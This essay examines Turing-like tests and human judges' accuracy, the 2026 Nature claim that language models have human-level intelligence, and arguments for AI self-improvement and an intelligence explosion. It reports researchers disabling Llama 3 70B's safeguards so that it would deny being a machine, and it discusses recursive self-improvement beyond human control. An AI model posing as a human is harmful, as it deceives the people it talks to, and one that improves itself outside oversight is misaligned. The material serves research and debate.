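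The researchers call the tests "Turing-like" because most of them leave out the questioning. They first collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. In the three language tasks, participants described a picture, said the first word that another word brought to mind, or held a conversation. In the three vision tasks, they named the main colour of a picture, listed three things in it, or looked at a picture while a device tracked their eyes. A judge then saw one finished answer or conversation and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

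The table gives the judges' accuracy, averaged over human and machine answers, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier, a statistical program the researchers trained on labelled examples.

| Task | Human judges | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 53% | Far better than people |
| Conversation | 57% | 66% |
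| Main colour | 58% | Worse than people |
| Objects in a picture | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 57% | 80% |

Human judges did only slightly better than chance on every task. The choice of task barely affected their accuracy, but it greatly affected the classifier's. The machines' answers must therefore have differed from the human ones in ways that most judges missed, at least outside the colour task.

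The starkest case is Blenderbot, an early Facebook chatbot. When it talked with another AI, judges called it human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for people talking to each other. Yet of all the language models in the conversation task, the classifier detected Blenderbot most easily.

This comparison favored the classifier, which had been trained on thousands of answers, while the people had no training. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only as many examples as people received in a short training round, it lost its lead on picture descriptions and did about as well as people on conversation. It stayed ahead on word association, objects and eye movements. The classifier was also less accurate on machines that weren't in its training data. On conversations with these machines, it did slightly worse than people, although it was given only single sentences and they saw the whole exchange.

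AI judges range from reliable detectors to models that do worse than chance. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine AI models that could process audio on recorded spoken dialogues. They classified 45% of them correctly on average, against 73% for people, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, managed 63%. Several models labelled nearly everything human. These were general models without special training for the task, and they had to judge cues such as tone of voice, so the result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues'.

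Zhang and colleagues also looked for people who were better judges. Gender and level of education made no difference. Thirty-three AI experts recognised machine-written language more often than other people, but they were no better at recognising human answers. Judges did slightly better with training that gave feedback on each verdict, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Letting the judge ask questions made the largest difference. In a live three-party version, a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, for between one and twenty exchanges. The judges were right every time. They could pick the topic and ask about age or family, which the model handled badly despite its made-up profile. It sometimes refused a question by saying that it was an AI program. Even when the researchers asked the human witnesses to imitate a machine, the judges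 always told them apart from the model.

The perfect record ended when the researchers repeated the live test with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta whose safeguards they had switched off so that it wouldn't refuse questions or admit to being a machine. In 188 games of up to eight exchanges, the 28 judges made some mistakes, though fewer as the conversations got longer. So the safeguards that developers had added to GPT-3.5 helped give it away, and its failure is weak evidence of what such models could do without them.

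Most of the 37 systems are old, and the averages mix very weak imitators with strong ones. In a separate check, one newer model, GPT-4o, did all six tasks, and judges' accuracy against it ranged from 44% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues also directly compared humanlikeness with ability, using standard scores for the quality of picture descriptions. The system GIT scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP passed for human more often. They don't present their tests as a measure of intelligence, and this evidence supports that choice.

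### A panel with a few perfect judges

All these scores are averages over judges, and an average can hide people whom the machine never fools. Suppose that 10% of the interrogators in a three-party test always identify the machine, while the other 90% are right only 20% of the time. The average accuracy is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28,$$

so the machine wins 72% of its games. It passes easily, whether the mark is Turing's 30% or the stricter 50%, and yet one interrogator in ten can tell every time.

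The 72% is almost exactly what GPT-4.5 scored in San Diego. The San Diego interrogators could have been like this panel, though the similar scores don't prove it. Each interrogator was due to meet GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, and one correct verdict isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck.

The 90% in this example consistently misread the evidence. If they guessed instead, average accuracy would be 55% and the machine would win 45% of its games. A hundred games would usually be too few to show that this rate was below 50%, so the machine would again pass the usual statistical test, even though 10% of the judges were always right.

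Whether the average or the best interrogator should decide depends on what the test is for. If it is meant to show how often ordinary people will mistake the machine for a person, the average matters, and a few perfect judges change little. Turing's references to an average interrogator and non-expert jurors fit this use. But the claim that a machine is indistinguishable from a human is much stronger, and one judge who can reliably tell them apart refutes it.

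A machine that fails against the best interrogator may still be as intelligent as the witness it lost to, because a judge can identify a machine by clues that have nothing to do with thinking. A judge with 100% accuracy may have noticed that the machine loses track of an argument, which is a real weakness, or only that it never puts two spaces after a full stop. It would therefore be more useful to know what the best interrogators noticed than how many of them there were. An experimenter could test whether a clue mattered by removing it and running the games again. If correcting the spacing reduced the judges' accuracy to 50%, the machine's failure would have been superficial.

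Finding the best interrogators is also a practical problem. If 100 people each play ten games and all of them guess, the chances are about two in three that at least one will get nine or ten right. Calling the top scorer an expert who saw through the machine would then mistake luck for skill. The fair way is to choose the top scorers from qualifying games and then count only their verdicts in new games.

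The choice matters most when there are few judges. Suppose the Kurzweil–Kapor committee drew its three judges at random from a panel like this one, and each of the 90% would call the computer human 80% of the time. The computer would then convince at least two judges in about 81% of trials. If the committee instead used qualifying games to pick all three from the top tenth, the computer would convince none of them.

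### Proposals for expert judges

The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that began in 1991, was the obvious place to try out better judges. Critics had complained for years that its judges were untrained and had to decide too quickly, according to Rahimov and colleagues. The contest stopped after 2019 because its founder had died and the money had run out, a computer scientist whose society hosted it told Biever (2023) for *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail*. That was just before language models became good enough to be worth testing with trained judges.

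Rahimov and colleagues propose the Ultimate Turing Test, or Turing Test 2.0. The interrogator would have experience in detecting language models, and the human witness could be an expert in a field such as software engineering. Besides conversing, witnesses might have to write and debug a program, interpret a video, make a presentation or place an order online. Both the human and the machine could use the internet and other AI systems.

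An expert interrogator may still be comparing the machine with an ordinary person, but using an expert as the human witness raises the level the machine has to reach. If the human can debug a program in ten minutes and the machine can't, an interrogator doesn't need much skill to tell them apart.

A machine posing as an expert would also lose its best excuse. If it claims to be a software engineer, it can't answer a question about software with "no idea", as the San Diego persona could. But it would no longer have to hide what it knows about the subject, only how fast it can work. A pass would come closer to the gifted-human standard, at least within that field. However, as with a test of passing for an AI researcher, talking like an expert is easier than doing an expert's work. Rahimov and colleagues' proposal includes practical tasks to test whether the machine can do the work. The more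 those tasks count, the less the result depends on whether anybody mistakes the machine for a person.

Letting both witnesses consult other AI systems seems less wise, because if the human engineer pastes each question into a chatbot and sends back the reply, the interrogator is comparing two machines.

Choosing interrogators by experience may work less well than expected. Zhang and colleagues' AI experts had an advantage, but only with machine answers. In Rahimov and colleagues' one-window test with a persona, people who rated their experience with AI as advanced did worse than those who rated it as intermediate, though the groups were tiny and the result could easily be due to chance. People can use chatbots a lot, or know how they work, without having practised telling them from people. Qualifying games would measure that skill directly, without anyone having to decide in advance who counts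 as an expert.

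## The 2026 claim in Nature that AI has human-level intelligence

On 2 February 2026, Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) arguing that language models already have it. The subtitle is "The evidence is clear". The four scholars, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, had spent a year discussing the question at the University of California San Diego. (One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who worked on the Turing test experiments there.) Others had made the claim before. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, argued that language models already had generality, the key property of AGI.

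### From behaviour to general intelligence

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It takes breadth (ability in fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each).
2. Humans have general intelligence.
3. People recognise it in each other from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates.
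4. Machines shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than people.
5. Current language models have given stronger evidence than people usually ask of one another.

Chen told Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the article, that the conclusion was "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. Some people doubt that general intelligence exists at all, but they set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks this assumption is the important step and isn't convinced that Turing would have made it.

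The article uses clear cases to distinguish having general intelligence from lacking it, rather than an exact line, which would be arbitrary. People have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.

Much of the article is about what general intelligence does not require. It doesn't require perfection, since even experts have gaps in their own subjects, or universality, since no individual can do every cognitive task. People can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can, but that doesn't count against their general intelligence. A general intelligence also doesn't have to work like a human mind or surpass one.

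This is a fair answer to anyone who demands that a machine match the best human in every field. But a commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, in the thread *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), thinks the standard is too low. The commenter argues that an AI has far more data, memory and energy than any person, so it should do at least as well as a person with the same resources. The commenter likens the article's reasoning to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that "we achieved flight".

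Chen and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that models need vastly more examples than children do. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one year. This answer works for the question of how well a machine performs, but less well for the question of whether it has the same sort of mind as a person. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that such a large gap in the number of examples needed suggests an altogether different way of learning.

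### What the Turing test contributes

The article sorts the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes. The lowest, Turing-test level, takes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier takes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier takes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. In the article's judgement, the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two. (AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the top tier is no longer out of reach.)

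Several critics treat the Turing test as the main argument for the Nature claim. The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, calls the accumulated evidence "nothing more than a stale appeal to the Turing test". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also single out the use of the test and reply that chatbots such as Eugene Goostman "passed" by exploiting gullible judges.

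Without the San Diego experiments, the argument would lose GPT-4.5's 73% win rate and very little else. A model that reads PhD-level questions in several fields and answers them in clear prose has already shown that it is literate. The bottom tier, as described, doesn't even require a model to pass the Turing test. GPT-4o without a persona won only 21% of its games, although it could hold an adequate conversation.

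The 73% figure is also slightly awkward evidence for this argument, because it measures humanlikeness, which Chen and colleagues say a general intelligence doesn't need.

Removing the expert tier would weaken the case far more. The remaining evidence would be that machines can chat, and every doubt about lay judges and five-minute games would apply to it.

Feser does have a point, because both tiers rely on Turing's principle of judging a machine by what it does rather than how it does it. The argument doesn't need the Turing test result, but it depends on that principle, because if good output isn't evidence of intelligence, neither the olympiad medals nor the small talk is evidence of it.

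### Block's lookup table

The best-known objection to the principle is the machine discussed earlier with Turing's own standard, which takes its replies from a giant stored table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block works out how such a machine would pass an hour-long test.

People could type only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, programmers go through them all and keep those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, perhaps the reply that his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores these conversations. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

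This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. So two systems could behave identically even if only one of them were intelligent.

The table would again be impossibly large. Starting from an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences, Block supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100. The number of conversations is then

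$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}.$$

Block replies that this doesn't matter, because his argument targets a definition of intelligence, and Copeland agrees that an imaginary machine can refute one. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) uses the physical limits on storing and transmitting information to calculate how long a real memorising machine could last in a Turing test. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the result as no more than a few seconds.

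In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the table to argue against the Nature article. He argued that if the table can do every task that goes through a keyboard, intelligence can't consist in doing those tasks. Another reader asked whether any performance, however good, would persuade him by itself. "No, of course not," Maudlin answered, and added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output needn't be larger than the universe.

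That last remark assumes the point in dispute. The table is unintelligent because we know that it only looks things up, and a language model can't work that way. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the San Diego models, has about 405 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to hold such a table even for a single message, so it must work out its replies from something vastly more compact than a list of them. This doesn't prove that the model thinks, but the reason for calling the table unintelligent doesn't apply to it.

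Block is more open to intelligent machines than Maudlin's use of the example suggests. If engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, Block says, its intelligence would belong to the machine and not just to the engineers, as a child's intelligence is not merely the parents'. Block also imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have quite different mental machinery, and says that denying they were intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". The table lacks a certain richness in how it processes information, and Block admits having no good account of what that richness is.

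If Block is right, good behaviour can't guarantee intelligence, but it can still be evidence for it, and the Nature argument requires only evidence. His argument also gives us a reason to look at how a model produces its answers. One commenter on Leiter Reports cites studies that trace a model's internal computations and find, for example, signs that it plans before it writes. For someone who accepts Block's argument, such findings should count for more than another exam result.

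### Knowing where the machine came from

Maudlin's second objection, which doesn't depend on imaginary machines, is that it is reasonable to take a person's intelligence for granted after a short conversation and to doubt a machine's after the same conversation, because a team of engineers built the machine to produce such conversation. Similarly, a glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it would no longer be enough if you knew that a lot of people had been making fake fruit. Maudlin says that treating the person and the machine differently takes all the evidence into account and is not a bias.

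To illustrate this objection, suppose that someone judging apples at a glance accepts every real one and one in five fakes. If one item in a thousand is fake, an item that passes has a 99.98% chance of being real. If half the items are fake, the chance drops to 83%. So a standard that is good enough for people may not be good enough for machines, which is a real problem for the claim that both should face the same standard.

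But more tests can make up the difference. If the shopper also smells and squeezes the item, and each of these checks also lets through one fake in five, the 83% rises to over 99%. Evidence accumulates this way only if the checks are independent. If the fakes that look real also smell and feel real, three checks are hardly better than one.

The main question seems to be whether the Nature article's evidence is independent in this way. Olympiad problems, professional exams and small talk draw on fairly different abilities in a person, but a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including old exams, might use that writing to help with all of them.

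Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer some evidence of this. They cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models weren't using it. The models also became unstable when the questions changed slightly. In another study, models often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

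These findings are a good reason to distrust exam scores. But the researchers detected the difference from behaviour, by varying the questions, so the remedy may be better tests rather than an end to judging by results. Unsolved problems are especially useful because the training data can't contain their answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount AI's solutions to open problems as quick recombinations of existing techniques, but the problems AI had solved when they wrote were minor compared with those it solved later in 2026.

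Alfredo Vannacci makes a stronger claim about origins in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter that Nature published in April. Vannacci argues that the article treats both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. We credit people with intelligence because nobody has another explanation for what they do. But engineers optimised language models statistically to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that is already a sufficient explanation for what the models do. To establish anything more, one would have to show behaviour that this mechanism can't fully account for.

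No machine could meet that demand, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. The same may be true of brains. If neuroscientists completely explained human behaviour, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, accepts that a model's inner workings are enormously complex but maintains that this doesn't make them mysterious. Yet "it predicts the next token" describes what training rewarded without explaining how the model does it. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still can't explain in detail how the models' abilities arose.

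A story in Block suggests a better way to think about origins. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so he is certain to win one game or draw both. People stop taking his results as a sign of genius once they learn how he produces the moves. Block also judges the lookup table by how it works, and says it would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident rather than a programmer had created it. A machine's history is relevant as a clue to how it works, but it isn't needed once there is direct evidence of that.

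### A human yardstick, without a body or goals

Some critics hold that nothing can be generally intelligent without a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias. They say that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien who spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous that the article defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, which is itself anthropocentric, yet rejects an objection for being anthropocentric. The radio alien might well be intelligent, but if controlling a body is one of the core human abilities, the alien doesn't have AGI as the article defines it.

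A defender of the article could answer that moving one's limbs isn't a *cognitive* task, or that "almost all" leaves room for an exception. But much then depends on what "cognitive" covers. Feser complains that the article never defines the word, and that the definition is circular if it just means "requiring intelligence". Story's objection is right about the wording, though the wording looks fixable. The definitions of AGI that list ten specific abilities, for example, at least let readers see what is included and dispute it.

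Hawking's case suggests that a mind can keep its intelligence after losing most movement, but it doesn't show that a mind could have acquired that intelligence without ever having dealt with the physical world. As Will Conner points out in the same thread, Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative for his whole life.

Conner also argues that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when it meets new situations. The article concedes that language models don't do this independently, but it compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which it says would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. A commenter on Leiter Reports finds the comparison misleading, because people believed that the oracle had purposes of its own and merely chose to wait. The commenter argues that if a system has no purposes of its own, the generality belongs to the user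 who decides what to ask.

Another commenter there replies that models already set subgoals while solving a problem, and that companies have an obvious safety reason not to sell products with unpredictable aims. That makes the lack of independent goals partly a design choice. The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a subgoal still serves a task someone else set.

### Feser's conjurors

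Feser rejects the idea of weighing evidence about machine intelligence. He draws an analogy with the stage magicians Penn and Teller. We know their act isn't real magic because methods such as sleight of hand can't produce magic, so we don't need to infer that trickery is the "best explanation" of it. Feser argues that computers, likewise, can only simulate intelligence because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. For him, real intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. Better training might stop a machine from giving itself away, but in his view this would only make the simulation more convincing.

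The analogy breaks down because a woman whom a magician has "sawn in half" is still in one piece, whereas a correct proof is still correct, and mathematicians can build on it, even if the machine that produced it only simulates reasoning. Feser could fairly reply that a calculator also gives correct sums and understands nothing. But then the machine's ability is real, and the disagreement is only about whether it also understands anything.

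A single neuron responds to chemistry, not to meaning, so anyone who thinks that brains produce thought would need a further reason to say that computers can't.

Readers of Feser's blog asked whether the argument implies that there is something a computer will never do because it isn't really intelligent. The post contains no example. If no such thing exists, then no exam result or discovery could count against Feser's view, and the view doesn't help us predict what machines will be able to do.

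### A kind of mind or a degree of ability

Much of this dispute comes from the two senses of "intelligence" that Kabbach separates: the faculty all people share and the ability by which they can be ranked. Block explicitly means the first, so "human-level" describes a kind of mind, which is also what Feser is arguing about.

The Nature article's conclusion is also about a kind of intelligence, the general intelligence that every ordinary person has. Its best evidence, however, is about degree, since most people will never win a medal at a mathematics olympiad. The article argues that if ordinary conversation is enough to credit a person with general intelligence, a gold medal must be more than enough to credit a machine with it.

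It is safe to infer that a person who can do hard things can do easy ones, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly point to a possum's ear. Machines' abilities don't have to go together in this way. A commenter on Leiter Reports describes an experiment in which the economist Gary Smith asked chatbots to draw a possum and label parts of its body. They drew the animal well but put the labels more or less anywhere. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thought this was probably an engineering problem that would disappear within a few years. That may well be right, but a child who can name a dog's ear can find a possum's without any special help. Testers therefore have to check whether a machine can do easy things, rather than infer it from success at hard ones.

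*Turing cycles*, a blog reply from the same week, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", and so answers the article's question yes in one sense and no in another. It also objects to the article's shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people use for something close to superintelligence. A reader who agrees that a chatbot is generally intelligent, as ordinary people are, may conclude that it must also be capable of transforming science.

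The article doesn't support that step. It puts revolutionary discoveries in the superhuman tier and doesn't require them for general intelligence, since hardly anybody makes one. Someone could accept all of its premises and still not know whether the machine could do a good researcher's job.

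## The argument from human-level AI to rapid self-improvement

The best-known argument that AI will rapidly improve itself comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It begins with a machine cleverer than anyone alive. Some later versions begin instead with human-level AI, where "human-level" means the level of an average person.

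### Good's threshold

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. (He attached a condition, which Vernor Vinge includes when quoting him in *Technological Singularity*. The machine has to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.)

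Good's argument depends on the words "however clever". A machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity is, by definition, better at AI research than the best AI researchers. An average man doesn't design machines, so if Good had written "any average man", a machine could meet the definition without being as good at designing machines as the experts who do.

Good (1962) had sketched a route to such a machine three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested the main problem might be to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed this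 would happen in 1978.

In the same essay, Good considered what would happen if machines never got that far. They might have an immense memory but be suited only to work that needs "a modicum of intelligence". They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired "by gifted human standards". Good expected even these machines to transform research and trade, but not to set off an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the main hope for one would then be specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that machines had no such ceiling, but he evidently didn't believe that speed and memory could make up for a lack of talent.

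Others set the threshold lower. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Then it would begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Other researchers told Darrach this timetable was somewhat wishful, and many suggested fifteen years. The quotation gives no reason why a machine of average intelligence could turn itself into a genius, when many people of average intelligence don't become geniuses however long they study.

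### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a more careful version. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long.
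2. **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise also assumes that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

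The extension premise covers the whole distance from an average person's intelligence to beyond that of the cleverest. It relies on people having built the first AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, rather than on the average-level machine improving itself. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it wouldn't produce geniuses. Simulating a brain in software may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

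Large language models seem to meet this requirement. Developers have repeatedly changed the algorithm, the data or the amount of computing power and trained a new model. On an index of general capability kept by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026.

The amplification premise is Good's argument again. An AI+ can design something more intelligent than people can, the new system can design something better still, and so on. The premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

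If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, but he expects a 10% gain to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger.

### The average person can't do AI research

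An average adult can't design a better language model, and probably couldn't say what is wrong with the current design. A machine with exactly the same abilities therefore couldn't build a better version of itself. The LessWrong comment about "foom" was based on this doubt. Minsky's prediction, as Darrach reported it, fails for the same reason, unless the machine has some advantage that an average person lacks.

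The objection doesn't affect Good, whose machine is far above average. It doesn't refute Chalmers either, because people do the improving until there is an AI+. But it does limit how fast things can go. While a machine is too weak to contribute to research, it improves only as fast as human researchers can improve it, and reaching the average person's level doesn't speed them up. (It might do so indirectly, by taking over their paperwork.)

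A machine as good as an ordinary professional researcher, though much worse than the best, would add to the research workforce well before it became an AI+. The threshold that matters for self-improvement is therefore somewhere between the average adult and Good's "however clever", and probably nearer to the second.

Chalmers provides some of the best evidence for the objection, though for a different purpose. To show that small differences in design ability can have large effects, he contrasts Turing, who designed a computer, with the average human, who designs "nothing of importance". This supports the amplification premise by suggesting that a slightly better designer can produce something far better. But it also suggests that a machine with average design ability would have nothing to amplify.

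### Copies and speed

A company that has trained one machine can run thousands of copies of it, which is an advantage that no average person has. Suppose that each attempt at some research step succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If *p* is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but at least one of 5,000 attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 99.3%. If *p* is one in a million, 5,000 attempts have only a 0.5% chance of producing a success, and it takes five million to reach 99.3%, while if *p* is zero, no number of copies will help.

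Whether an average person's chance is small or zero depends on the step. A good deal of AI research consists of trying variations, such as a different mixture of training text, and someone with a little instruction might stumble on a good one. Inventing a new learning algorithm is another matter. A person who doesn't know any calculus could try for a thousand lifetimes without getting anywhere. (Strictly speaking, even random typing has some chance of producing the right answer. With 27 possible characters, the chance of typing a particular 100-character answer is about one in 10<sup>143</sup>, which no number of copies would change.)

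The formula also assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies of one machine are likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose that *p* is 0.002 for half of all research steps and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.001, but 5,000 copies would succeed on only about 50% of steps, because they would almost always succeed on steps in the first half and never on those in the second. Five thousand different people would probably have more varied blind spots.

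However, copies can share what they learn much more easily than people can. Good pointed out in 1962 that linked machines could act as a single machine, whereas human committees have to communicate through "the slow medium of speech". If one copy learned calculus, the developers could give that knowledge to all of them. This would raise *p*, and when *p* is close to zero, raising it helps far more than adding copies.

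Machines can also run faster than people. Chalmers quotes an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made in 1996. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that machines equivalent to humans take over this work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

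$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Mathematically, speed becomes infinite after four years, though physical limits would end the process before then. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. But the process starts only if the machines can do a chip designer's job. If average people would never double a computer's speed, giving them a hundred times as long wouldn't help.

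One fast worker has an advantage over many copies because it can learn from each failure before trying again. Its chance of success may therefore rise over time, whereas 5,000 copies that start at once may all make the same mistake. The benefit is smaller when each attempt needs an experiment. If testing an idea means training a model for a month, a machine that thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait a month for the result.

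Chalmers doesn't count greater speed as greater intelligence, but he thinks a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. That seems right for a machine that can already do some research.

### Recognising a correct answer

The 99.3% is only the chance that at least one of the 5,000 answers is correct. On average, five will be right and 4,995 wrong. If the machine can't identify the right ones and picks an answer at random, it will be right 0.1% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

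When right answers are rare, even a fairly good check accepts mostly wrong ones. Suppose about five in 5,000 answers are right, and the check accepts all of them but also 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept about fifty wrong answers, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. To raise that to 99%, the check would have to accept only about one in 100,000 wrong answers.

This matters even more when research steps build on each other. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 0.001. If the machine can check every step before moving on, it will complete all ten about 93% of the time with 5,000 attempts at each. If it can check only the finished result, a single attempt has to get all ten steps right, which has a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of happening, so even 5,000 copies would almost certainly fail.

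In some fields, checking is cheap and reliable. The rules of Go say who has won, which lets a program improve without a teacher. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, describes a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that trained only by playing itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the earlier version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player. (AlphaGo got better at playing Go, not at designing Go programs, so this wasn't self-improvement in Good's sense.)

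AI research is harder to check than Go. A test score can show that a new training method helped, but getting the score may require an expensive training run, and a method that raises the score may not make the model better at anything else. There is no quick test of whether a research question is worth asking. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast about language models, predicted that trial-and-error training would not generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to verify. It therefore expected no runaway self-improvement in "soft" fields, though this leaves open how much of AI research is soft.

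Human experts could do the checking instead, but they would soon limit the pace, because one expert spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 answers would need about 21 working weeks. An average-level machine could do some of the checking, because recognising an answer is often easier than finding one. But judging whether a proposed learning algorithm is any good takes more knowledge than seeing whether a key opens a lock.

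### Average in conversation, expert at programming

A machine's abilities can be uneven, so it might chat like an ordinary teenager but program like an expert. Its programming ability may be the only one that matters for self-improvement.

Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion requires only what he calls a self-amplifying capacity, not general intelligence. A capacity is self-amplifying if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems that have it. His example is programming ability. He adds that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level in overall intelligence, if it could improve itself or design better systems.

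This seems to be the best reply to the objection, but anyone who gives it must abandon the claim that average intelligence is enough. The machine can improve itself because it is an expert programmer, and its average conversational ability is irrelevant. A Turing test in which nobody asks for a program is therefore the wrong test, because it doesn't measure programming skill.

The reply also shows a problem with ranking all minds on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that the usual scale places "narrow AI" below humans, even where it outperforms them, because it can do only a few things. Someone who used that scale to judge when self-improvement could start might overlook a narrow system that was superb at AI research.

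An explosion that began with programming might not improve other abilities much, such as doing science or making peace. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make the explosion interesting, partly because a system that lacked an ability might still build another system that had it. But he regards the strength of these connections as an open question.

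### From the village idiot to Einstein

One reply is that an average-level machine couldn't do research, but that this would hardly matter because the machine would reach genius level almost at once. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* gives the usual reason. Yudkowsky replaces the scale of intelligence people imagine, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein, with a much longer one on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left-hand end. He puts the idiot and Einstein at almost the same point because their brains have the same parts and differ by, at most, some "engine tweaks". When Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

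Good's example of a baby Newton, who costs only slightly more than an ordinary baby, rests on much the same idea. If that idea is right, the difference between the average-human and gifted-human standards matters little in practice, because a machine that met the first would soon meet the second.

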